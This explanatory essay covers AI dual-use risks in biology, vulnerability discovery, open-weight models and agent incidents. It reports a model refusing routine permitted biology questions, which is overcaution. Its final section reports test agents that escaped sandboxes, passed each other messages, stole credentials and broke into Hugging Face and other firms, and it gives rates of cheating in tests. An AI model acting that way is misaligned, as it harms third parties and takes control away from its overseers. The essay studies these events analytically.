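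Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm, and says the cases are not evidence that an attack is imminent. But Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who saw the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work, The New York Times reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. He may be right about some of them, but a military address and a vague progress report are only grounds for suspicion. Even if the scientists acted in good faith, that wouldn't settle the question, because most researchers in the Soviet Biopreparat programme thought their work was basic or defensive.

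The report also can't show how much difference Claude made. These were working scientists with laboratories, and several could presumably have written their grant applications without it. The report can't show how common such work is either, since Anthropic picked the most notable cases it had found. In a separate check of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, Anthropic counted about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It understandably withheld the names of the countries, the institutions and most of the agents, so nobody outside the company can check its judgement.

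Even so, the cases suggest that focusing on novices gives an incomplete picture of the danger. Hong's trial tested novices, and the first biology thresholds are about them, but the people in the report were professionals with some connection to a state. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, adds that no law required the company to stop them. A developer that didn't look for such users would not have found any to report.

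### Biologists who are refused

Stricter filters would catch more of these cases, but they would also refuse more honest biologists, who are far more numerous. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking several models about a method for removing human DNA from patients' samples, which makes infections easier to identify. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, and so did four models whose weights anyone can download. A colleague who knows the method well scored the best downloadable model's answer at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%.

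This was one question with one judge, so it is weak evidence of how often such refusals happen. But the refusal wasted a scientist's time and prevented nothing, because good answers were available elsewhere for as little as five cents. The researcher adds that an earlier Claude model had refused test questions about the structure of DNA, yet freely discussed the genetics of dangerous viruses in the same week. Filters like this will drive honest users to models with fewer safeguards. METR expects early use to help, since developers can reduce false alarms once customers complain.

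The most promising answer is *verified access*. A biologist proves who she is and where she works, and the developer relaxes its filters for her account while keeping records of how she uses it. Everyone else can still ask about biology, except for the most sensitive parts. DNA suppliers similarly check the customer as well as the sequence. Verified access addresses the main weakness of classifiers by adding information about the user that isn't in the question. Anthropic already exempts some users from its classifiers, and concluded from the venom and toxin cases that trusted user programmes are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological abilities.

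A developer that required proof of employment would keep out most novices and anyone who wants to stay anonymous. This would do less to stop the people in Anthropic's report, because some of them were virologists at real institutions, and the bird flu researcher had credible credentials. The developer could screen users better by also asking what the project is and whether a safety committee has approved it, but this would take longer, and a committee inside a state weapons programme would approve whatever it was told to.

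Developers can also refuse access to whole countries, as Anthropic does. This is simple, but it shuts out the ordinary civilian scientists behind most of the 35 projects, and the determined ones got access anyway. Students, independent researchers and small laboratories could also have trouble getting access, even where the models are sold, because they have no well-known employer to vouch for them. Cheap identity checks would help them, and so would a scheme that several developers accept, so that biologists don't have to apply to each company separately.

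Verified access is worth having for the most capable models, which still provide help that people can't get elsewhere. It only adds paperwork when a free model can answer the question just as well.

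## AI models that find software flaws

Developers can train a chatbot to refuse questions about weapons, but they can't sensibly train it to refuse to look for software mistakes, because programmers need that help every day. Some mistakes are *vulnerabilities*, which let an outsider do something the program's owner didn't intend. The worst let a stranger on the internet run commands on somebody else's server without a password. Owners and thieves look for vulnerabilities in the same way, so nobody can tell from the search alone whether the person searching plans to repair the program or break into it.

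The owner then writes a *patch*, a change to the program that removes the flaw, while the thief writes an *exploit*, a program that takes advantage of it. Who gains depends on how long the flaw goes unfixed. Before the patch is released, somebody else may find the flaw too. Once it is released, attackers can study it to learn what the flaw was, so anyone who hasn't installed it is in more danger than before.

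Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that an attacker discovers a particular flaw. If the owner takes three months to write a patch, the chance that an attacker finds the flaw before then is 1 − 0.99^3, or about 3%. If AI raises the monthly chance to 20%, this becomes 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49%. The numbers are invented, but they show why keeping a flaw secret during a slow repair becomes riskier as flaws become easier to find.

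### Disclosure with a deadline

In the 1990s, companies often ignored researchers who privately reported flaws. Some researchers published everything at once instead, which forced companies to act but also helped attackers. The compromise is *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the software's maker in private, allows a fixed time for a patch, and then publishes. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws, made 90 days the best-known deadline. If the maker patches the flaw in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users can install the patch.

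This guideline is voluntary, but companies have some reason to act because they know the flaw will become public even if they do nothing. It can't stop a finder who would rather sell the flaw, and governments are among the buyers.

AI has made the right deadline harder to choose. If attackers are more likely to find the same flaw, 90 days is too long. But AI also produces far more reports, so the people who write the patches may need more time.

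### The export controls of 2013

Governments tried a different approach through the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries coordinate their export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. In December 2013 the members added controls related to *intrusion software*, roughly, software designed to evade a computer's defences and then take data or change how programs run. They were responding to reports that European companies had sold spying tools to governments that used them against dissidents. The controls covered the systems for producing, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself.

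Researchers objected most strongly to the control on knowledge. To convince a company that a flaw is serious, a researcher often has to demonstrate what an attacker could do with it. If the company was abroad, the demonstration could count as an export that needed a licence. A multinational company could have the same problem when its staff in several countries worked on the same attack. Applying for licences would slow researchers down but not attackers, who would ignore the requirement. When the American government proposed rules to implement the controls in 2015, it received more than 200 comments, most of them critical, and went back to renegotiate the controls.

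In December 2017 the members exempted knowledge people exchange to report and repair flaws or respond to an attack. The exemption depends on purpose, as the definition of a chemical weapon does. Purpose is easier to judge here, because a researcher who sends details to the company that can repair the flaw very probably wants it repaired.

The controls still apply to companies that sell spying systems, but they are poorly suited to AI. They cover products specially designed for intrusion, and a general-purpose model that is good at finding flaws probably isn't one. China has also never joined the arrangement. The main restriction on the most capable model of early 2026 came from the company that made it.

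### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company was worried about large-scale AI-driven attacks that year and was giving the model to a group of large technology and cybersecurity companies. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and CrowdStrike, and its stated aim is to give defenders a head start. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published a model card, which describes a model's abilities and tests, without also selling the model.

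In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. He also points out that Mythos is a general-purpose model. This makes the problem hard to avoid, because a developer can build a hacking tool unintentionally by making its model better at programming and reasoning.

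### The attack on HAWK

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview, which could find programmers' mistakes, also found a flaw in the mathematics of HAWK, a method of *digital signature*. Browsers use digital signatures to check that a website is genuine. A large enough quantum computer could forge most of the signatures in use today, so NIST, the American standards agency, is running a competition for replacements. HAWK had survived two years of expert review and reached the third round.

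The model found and checked its attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The one researcher who supervised it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break, but the designers would have had to double the size of the keys to restore the original strength, and the scheme would have lost much of its appeal. Anthropic told the designers in June and published the attack on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day.

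The weakness in HAWK was disclosed under nearly ideal conditions. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes HAWK as experimental, and nobody was relying on it, so there were no systems to patch or users to attack. The competition exists to expose such weaknesses early. In an earlier competition, researchers completely broke the candidate SIKE in an hour on a laptop.

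A similar flaw in a widely used signature method would be much worse. The method's designers couldn't simply publish a patch, because browsers, banks and governments would all have to switch to a different method, which could take years. A 90-day disclosure deadline would then do more harm than good, but keeping the flaw secret for a long time would also be dangerous if other people's models could find it. Anthropic says academics, governments and industry should consider beforehand what a researcher ought to do in that situation, but it doesn't offer an answer.

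The company's other result that day concerned AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The model made the best attack on a simplified version 200 to 800 times faster, though the attack is still completely impractical and the real cipher is unaffected. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) describes the two findings as very different in quality. The AES work is most interesting for how long it took to check. The model found the attack in about a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was right.

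### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers of about 70% of websites. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes PHP's small security team as a mix of volunteers and paid contractors. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says that a developer noticed the first signs of a serious flaw in 2024. Nobody then knew how to exploit it, and every proposed repair had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software. The team worked by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation, a non-profit that pays some of the developers, calls the delay "a structural failure".

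On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server. OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw that day. The foundation says the two discoveries were independent, which suggests that a flaw one team can find with AI won't stay secret for long. However, Calif was auditing PHP in a programme that OpenAI runs, so it isn't surprising that both were examining the same software at the same time.

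Repairing the flaw and a related one took 71 days, even with people working through weekends towards the end. Whittaker's (2026) *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* says that the largest web hosting companies were to get the fixes during that time, ahead of the public, because they could protect many sites at once. The public release was due on 21 October. Redmond's (2026) *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* quotes the advance notice, in which the PHP team reserved the right to release the patches sooner if details became public or attacks began.

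On 20 October a pseudonymous user of an internet forum leaked some of the details. Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, reports that French public administrations, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna took websites offline until they could install the patches, which came out the next day.

At least one attacker hadn't needed the leak. Amazon later found that somebody had tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October against a decoy server the company runs to observe criminals. Nobody knows whether this person stole the information or discovered the flaws independently. The internet company Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the patches came out, hundreds of thousands within two hours of their release, and then millions.

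These were attempts, and far fewer succeeded. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reported that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful exploitations by 29 October. Another firm, Dream, described an attack by a suspected Chinese group on a network connected to the US government. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that the attackers took over 25 servers and describes the exploit as AI-assisted. This was serious for the victim, but smaller than the attacks on a large part of the web that people had feared.

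In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the industry overreacted. The low number of successful attacks can't settle this, because either an exaggerated danger or effective preparations could explain it. Whittaker, who had expected a wave of attacks, credits the early patches for large hosts, but also luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. It is difficult to call the alarm baseless when there were millions of attempts. Going offline for a day was probably reasonable for a university, though it would have been much more disruptive for a hospital or an online shop.

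The response to the next flaw went less well. Two days after the October patches, somebody publicly disclosed a related flaw, and *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that a patch was not due until 19 November. Attackers therefore had almost four weeks to study the flaw while website owners had no official patch. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the release that day repaired seven critical flaws, one of which resulted from an incomplete repair in October. Working faster would have shortened the wait but might have led to more incomplete repairs.

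### Attacks that people carried out with AI

Anthropic disclosed the clearest early case of AI-assisted hacking in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). The company was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers got into only a few of these organisations.

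The degree of automation matters more than the number of victims. A group that needs people for only a tenth or a fifth of the work could in principle attack five to ten times as many targets with the same staff. In practice it would gain less if the people were still doing the hardest parts. The figures also come from the company whose product the attackers used. It could see their requests better than anyone else, but outsiders can't easily check its account. The model was weaker than Mythos Preview, so keeping the newest model from the public would not have prevented this campaign. (Cases in which AI agents broke into systems that nobody had told them to attack are a separate problem.)

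Many attackers don't need new flaws. In October 2026 the American security agencies FBI, CISA and NSA, with partners in several countries, warned about hackers linked to the Chinese government. Their advisory, *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), lists eight flaws that entered the public catalogue between 2014 and 2023, and half of them date from 2016 or earlier. These flaws are useful to attackers only because many owners still haven't repaired or replaced the affected systems.

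### Who gets the head start

Giving defenders a powerful model first is sensible, especially when they are companies like those Anthropic chose. A repair by Apple or Amazon protects a huge number of people, and large companies have staff who can check what the model finds. But a private company decided who would be protected first, and a cybersecurity firm with access gains an advantage over competitors without it. Hospitals, town councils and small manufacturers mostly benefit indirectly, through patches from their suppliers, which don't fix software they wrote themselves.

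Choosing partners is hardest for free software like PHP, which large companies depend on but a few people maintain. The Alpha-Omega project helped the PHP Foundation scan PHP with Mythos earlier in 2026. Yet the foundation credits later reports from Calif, OpenAI and the security firm Wiz with showing how dangerous the old flaw was. Access to the best model evidently does not guarantee that it will expose the most important problem in time.

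Anthropic's lead was also short. OpenAI reported the PHP flaw 126 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This shows that a rival could find a flaw of the most serious kind about four months later, though one discovery doesn't prove that OpenAI's tools were equally good overall. In the April announcement that Willison quoted, Anthropic predicted that such abilities would soon spread. Models that anyone can download will gain them too, though one Chinese developer has removed hacking material from its model's training data to limit misuse. The PHP repair took 71 days from report to patch, so four months is long enough for one repair of that difficulty but not for two in a row. A team like PHP's can't work on many repairs at once the way large companies can.

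Finding flaws faster doesn't help much if nobody has time to repair them. According to the PHP Foundation, the PHP team announced 15 vulnerabilities between July and late October 2026. It also had to examine over 100 other reports that described no real flaw, repeated an earlier report or couldn't be reproduced. AI helps sort the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch. This is slow, but it is hard to recommend anything else when a careless change could break millions of websites. Anthropic also acknowledges that people following the usual processes are struggling to keep up with the bugs that models find.

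Even a finished patch protects only those who install it. In July 2026 the makers of WordPress, a popular program for running websites, released an emergency patch for a flaw that let strangers take over a site. Attackers were using the flaw about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) dates the first suspicious probe in the company's data to the same day. Wordfence also released firewall protection that day for customers of its paid services, which is another way wealthier defenders get help first.

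Suppose the number of unprotected servers halves every week as website owners install a patch. After 90 minutes, more than 99% of the servers are still unprotected. After four weeks, about 6% are, which is over 60,000 out of a million. Automatic updates would help most in the first 90 minutes, because no administrator can be expected to read a warning and respond to it that quickly.

The servers that remain vulnerable after four weeks are a different problem, because PHP's official patches cover only version 8.2 and later. Arghire (2026) notes in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that many servers run outdated versions. Their owners must move to a newer version, which may mean rewriting part of the website, or rely on partial protection such as a firewall. Giving defenders a head start does little for these servers and might even harm them, since attackers can try each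 flaw that defenders announce on servers that will never get the patch.

That is a reason to spend more on repairs, not to stop looking, because attackers would search anyway. Whittaker points out that large technology companies contribute far less to PHP than their use of it would justify. A developer that gives its model to defenders could also pay people to check the findings, write patches and support old versions for longer. This would especially help small projects, which can now get more reports of flaws than they can handle.

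## AI models whose weights anyone can download

Anthropic could choose who used Claude Mythos Preview because it kept the weights private. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes them, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and alter it. The developer then can't see what people ask, so it can't block a dangerous answer, ban a user or improve a filter for everyone. It also can't recall the model, because every copy runs without the developer's help. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes these losses as permanent.

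A downloaded model still refuses the dangerous requests it was trained to refuse, but anyone with the weights can remove this behavior through further training, called *fine-tuning*. Two kinds of protection last longer. If the developer left dangerous material out of the training data, the model lacks that knowledge until somebody adds it. Controls outside the model also work whichever model a person uses. For example, a DNA supplier can still refuse an order, and attackers can't exploit a security flaw that has already been repaired on a server.

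### The staged release of GPT-2

Since nobody can undo a release, a developer may prefer to release a model in stages. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (another word for weights). In February it published only a version about a twelfth as large, because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

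Outsiders could study each version before OpenAI released the next. One group found that readers rated news stories from the full model as only slightly more credible than those from the next largest, which suggested that releasing the full model would do little extra harm. But two Brown University graduates had already published their own copy of the full model in August, trained with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI's delay therefore lasted six months in practice instead of nine.

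Releasing a model in stages works best when misuse shows up quickly. Spam appears within days, but someone who uses a model to plan a biological attack might not be noticed for years.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a far more capable model in October 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more *post-training*, which is training on particular tasks after a model's initial training. Moonshot first offered the model through its own services and promised to release the weights within 12 days.

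During post-training, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws, which the company had not intended. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the post-training. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then tested how well versions trained with and without the security content could write working exploits for real flaws. Constantin (2026) gives the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

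| Model | Share of exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the hacking material | 90.5% |

The score would have risen by 57.2 points from one model to the next with the hacking material included. Removing it cut the rise by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Most of the rest presumably came from general programming practice, since a model that understands code better also gets better at finding ways the code can fail.

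The weights of the two models came out roughly 14 weeks apart. If the score had risen steadily, 9.5 points would correspond to a little over two weeks of progress. This estimate is probably too low, because scores tend to rise more slowly near the top of a test. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, and a harder test might have shown a larger difference. Moonshot also started from K3, so it could not leave out anything K3 had already learned.

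Filtering one model does even less if a competitor publishes a stronger one. Without filtering, Moonshot's model would have scored 90.5%, the highest of the open-weight models in the table. Filtering lowered its score by 9.5 points, but people could also download DeepSeek's model, which scored 85.7%. The best score available to a downloader therefore fell by only 4.8 points.

### Experiments with filtered training data

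Filtering has worked better in biology, where researchers applied it from the start of training. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, changing only the data. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords, about 8% of the documents. A milder filter used a second program in the last phase of training to keep flagged documents that looked harmless. The filtering needed less than 1% of the computing used for training.

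O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to dangerous work. Many published questions of this kind can be guessed without knowing the biology. Always picking the longest of the four options gets 46% right, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could guess, and added a version in which a model couldn't compare the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities in tests of common sense and of subjects such as law and history.

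The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million *tokens* (short pieces of text). Models whose dangerous knowledge had been suppressed after training resisted less than a tenth as much. The filtered models also still lacked the dangerous knowledge after fine-tuning on unrelated text, which matters because companies often adapt a downloaded model to their own documents.

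This resistance is less impressive when measured in money. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would take less than $100 of computing. The estimate assumes that the user already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model, so a novice's main obstacle would be expertise, not price. Larger models cost more to retrain. If the cost grew in proportion to size, retraining a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost something like $20,000, which a government or a rich group could easily afford.

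But when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, even the filtered models answered well. An AI agent that can search the web might find such a passage, though the researchers point out that its user could then have searched too. A safeguard that disrupts the use of such passages helped, but no combination of safeguards they tested withstood every attack. Teaching the models false biology often raised their scores on the dangerous topics, perhaps because the models picked up hints about which answers looked plausible.

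Newer work tries to make the gap in a model's knowledge harder to fill. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) left a subject out of the training data and also suppressed it during training, using medical text as a harmless substitute for dangerous material. Their billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one that had only been filtered. This is a large improvement, but 20 times $100 is still only $2,000, and nobody knows yet whether the factor would hold for a model thousands of times larger.

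*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes using filtering in hosted models. A company could offer the public a filtered version and give trusted users a complete one, which it could make by adding the missing material to the filtered version instead of training from scratch. Filtering is better suited to this arrangement than to open release, because the public never gets the weights and so can't retrain the model.

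The contrast between the biology experiments and Kimi K3.1 Pro is due partly to timing and partly to subject matter. Much of what a model needs for virology is facts discovered in laboratories, which it can't easily work out from other text. Hacking is closer to a skill, and a model can learn a good part of it from ordinary programming.

### Models of DNA and proteins

Because specialised biology models can't refuse requests, leaving data out of training is one of the few protections their developers can build in. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The training data for the protein model ESM3-open also lacks a large set of viral proteins.

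Maiwald and colleagues tested how well this works by training versions of another protein model, ESM-2, with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations change viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

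However, most of the loss was for retroviruses, and the researchers found little or no clear effect for several other virus families. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability for at most about $80, even in the largest model. Other researchers had already found that further training on the excluded genomes improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, of which only 3% had any safeguards. It also reports that 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that more than half of those were fully open. Many such tools come from universities, where scientists publish software so that colleagues can check and reuse it. A rule that ended this practice would slow a lot of medical research.

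The number is less alarming than it looks, because somebody still has to make the molecule. Enforcing a screening rule on DNA suppliers is also easier than enforcing a rule on everyone who might download a model.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Closed models are still ahead of open-weight models by less than a year. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind in hacking ability, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar figure, 4 to 8 months, for AI abilities in general.

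British and American government testers found Moonshot's Kimi K3 well behind the leading models. According to NIST, it reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, matched Claude Mythos 5 on three harder simulated networks. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 as a closed model in June, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about five months later, in November.

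*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the easiest of the three networks in 3 of 10 attempts, and Claude Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. That difference is too small to show which is better. Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network, although two newer OpenAI models had. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. The networks had no people defending them, so the results don't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

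A delay of 4 to 7 months helps defenders only if they have the closed model and use it. That is long enough to repair most software flaws, even one as difficult as the flaw in PHP, but too short for many institutions that run outdated servers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027, so hospitals that wait until then to start planning will be late.

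### The dispute over openness

Many people who worry about open weights also value them. AISI notes that a hospital or a company can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to its own work and rely on it not to change. Researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety work, and O'Brien and colleagues released theirs so that others could study how filtering affects a model.

Open weights also make users less dependent on a few companies and the governments that regulate them. Martin reports that in June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. A foreign bank that had built its defences around that model would have had to rebuild them. If the bank had downloaded an open model instead, nobody could have withdrawn it.

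According to Maier's summary, Moonshot also argues that open models aid defence by helping people check old code that rarely gets a security review, and that powerful abilities should spread gradually. The first point is a good one for small software projects, which seldom get early access to the best closed models. It also counts against Moonshot's own filter, because a model that is worse at exploiting flaws is probably worse at showing maintainers which flaws are serious.

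*Position* warns that a government could filter training data to remove historical events from a model, and that other developers who train on the same data might unknowingly spread the omission. Open weights partly remedy this, because users can restore the missing history as easily as an attacker can restore missing virology. Openness about the data would also help. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) credits several groups with publishing how they selected their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that no leading company that mentioned filtering for harmful content had given precise details.

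AISI argues for limits because a release can't be undone. This matters more in biology than in software, because developers can fix a flaw in a program within months, but no one can make people less susceptible to a new virus that quickly. It would therefore be reasonable for companies to publish most models freely, but to offer the strongest ones only as a hosted service for several months first, with independent tests of their biological abilities before the weights are released. Moonshot's 12-day wait was too short for that. A company that waited longer would lose some customers, and a competitor might publish a similar model in the meantime, so a voluntary promise to wait would be hard to keep.

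## AI agents that went beyond what their developers allowed

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Unlike in cases of misuse, where a person chooses the target, nobody at either company had picked these organisations. The companies were measuring how well the models could hack, partly to decide which safeguards each model would need on release. They had therefore switched off many of the usual safeguards and relied on a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, to contain each agent.

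### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a secret answer. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to leave each other messages and get online, and some searched other companies' systems for answers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

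Between 10 and 12 July, agents got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data and login details for its internal messaging. Over the following week, agents also took full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI, though the company says its customers' data and its products were unaffected. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and that the agents compromised credentials on four other platforms. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) notes that OpenAI's first report understated the number of outside organisations affected.

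The company had several chances to notice the problem earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the messages and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, but the people who handled it didn't know about the messages. They repaired the service, and the tests resumed. A security alert on 19 July led investigators to the agents. By then, Hugging Face had announced the break-in and contacted the FBI.

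OpenAI already had programs that monitor a model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working through a problem, but did not run them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be a little optimistic, since the company now knows what to look for.

METR and Redwood Research, another independent AI safety group, also investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) says about 1,200 agents were involved. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to cover only 7 to 13 July. That left out the warnings in May and most of the attack on OpenAI's own network, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI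 for information about the company's own mistakes.

### Three intrusions by Claude models

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the tests had left access open, so Claude, unlike OpenAI's agents, did not have to defeat a barrier.

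Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. In four runs it attacked the same company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Each time it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful program that ran on 15 real computers within about an hour, and used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. It had noted in its reasoning that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but concluded that the internet it saw was simulated. An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped once it worked out that the target was real.

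The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began the review, and had identified the incidents by the next day. A similar search could have found them in the spring.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. But Claude may never have come across a real system in most runs, so this rate doesn't show that it almost always leaves such systems alone. Anthropic also notes that the newest model behaved best, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

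### How often agents break the rules in tests

Deliberate tests give better estimates of how often agents misbehave, because every run gives the agent an opportunity to do so. Anthropic tests its models in a sandbox it has weakened on purpose. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports how often the models used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. The security company Gray Swan runs agents from several developers through 25 scenarios and publishes their rates of cheating in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026).

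| What the test counts | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which the model used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox (Anthropic) | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Runs in which the agent cheated on its task (Gray Swan) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
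| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The 3.1% and 0.8% rates measure different things, so they don't show which company's model is safer. Anthropic's test measures whether a model takes an opening that somebody has left for it, not whether it could get out of a properly secured sandbox. Gray Swan counts cheating, which an agent can do without leaving its sandbox. Neither rate is the chance that an agent will break into a stranger's computer.

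Comparisons within each test are more useful. The rate for Mythos 5, one of the models in the July disclosures, was more than twelve times that of its successor, so developers can apparently reduce this behaviour a great deal. The rates for Google's two Gemini models differ almost eightfold, so a buyer can't judge a model by its developer alone.

Even 3.1% is a lot for a system that people run constantly. If an agent faced 22 such opportunities and the outcomes were independent, it would have about a 50% chance of taking at least one. The true rate may also be higher than the measured rate. Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected a test, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

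### Why the agents did it

An agent that breaks into another company's systems may just be pursuing its assigned task by forbidden means. It may instead have a habit of cheating because its training rewarded cheating, or a goal of its own that it would keep pursuing after the task ended. Clear limits might be enough for an overzealous agent, and better training rewards could break a bad habit, but an agent with its own goal might respect the limits only while somebody was watching.

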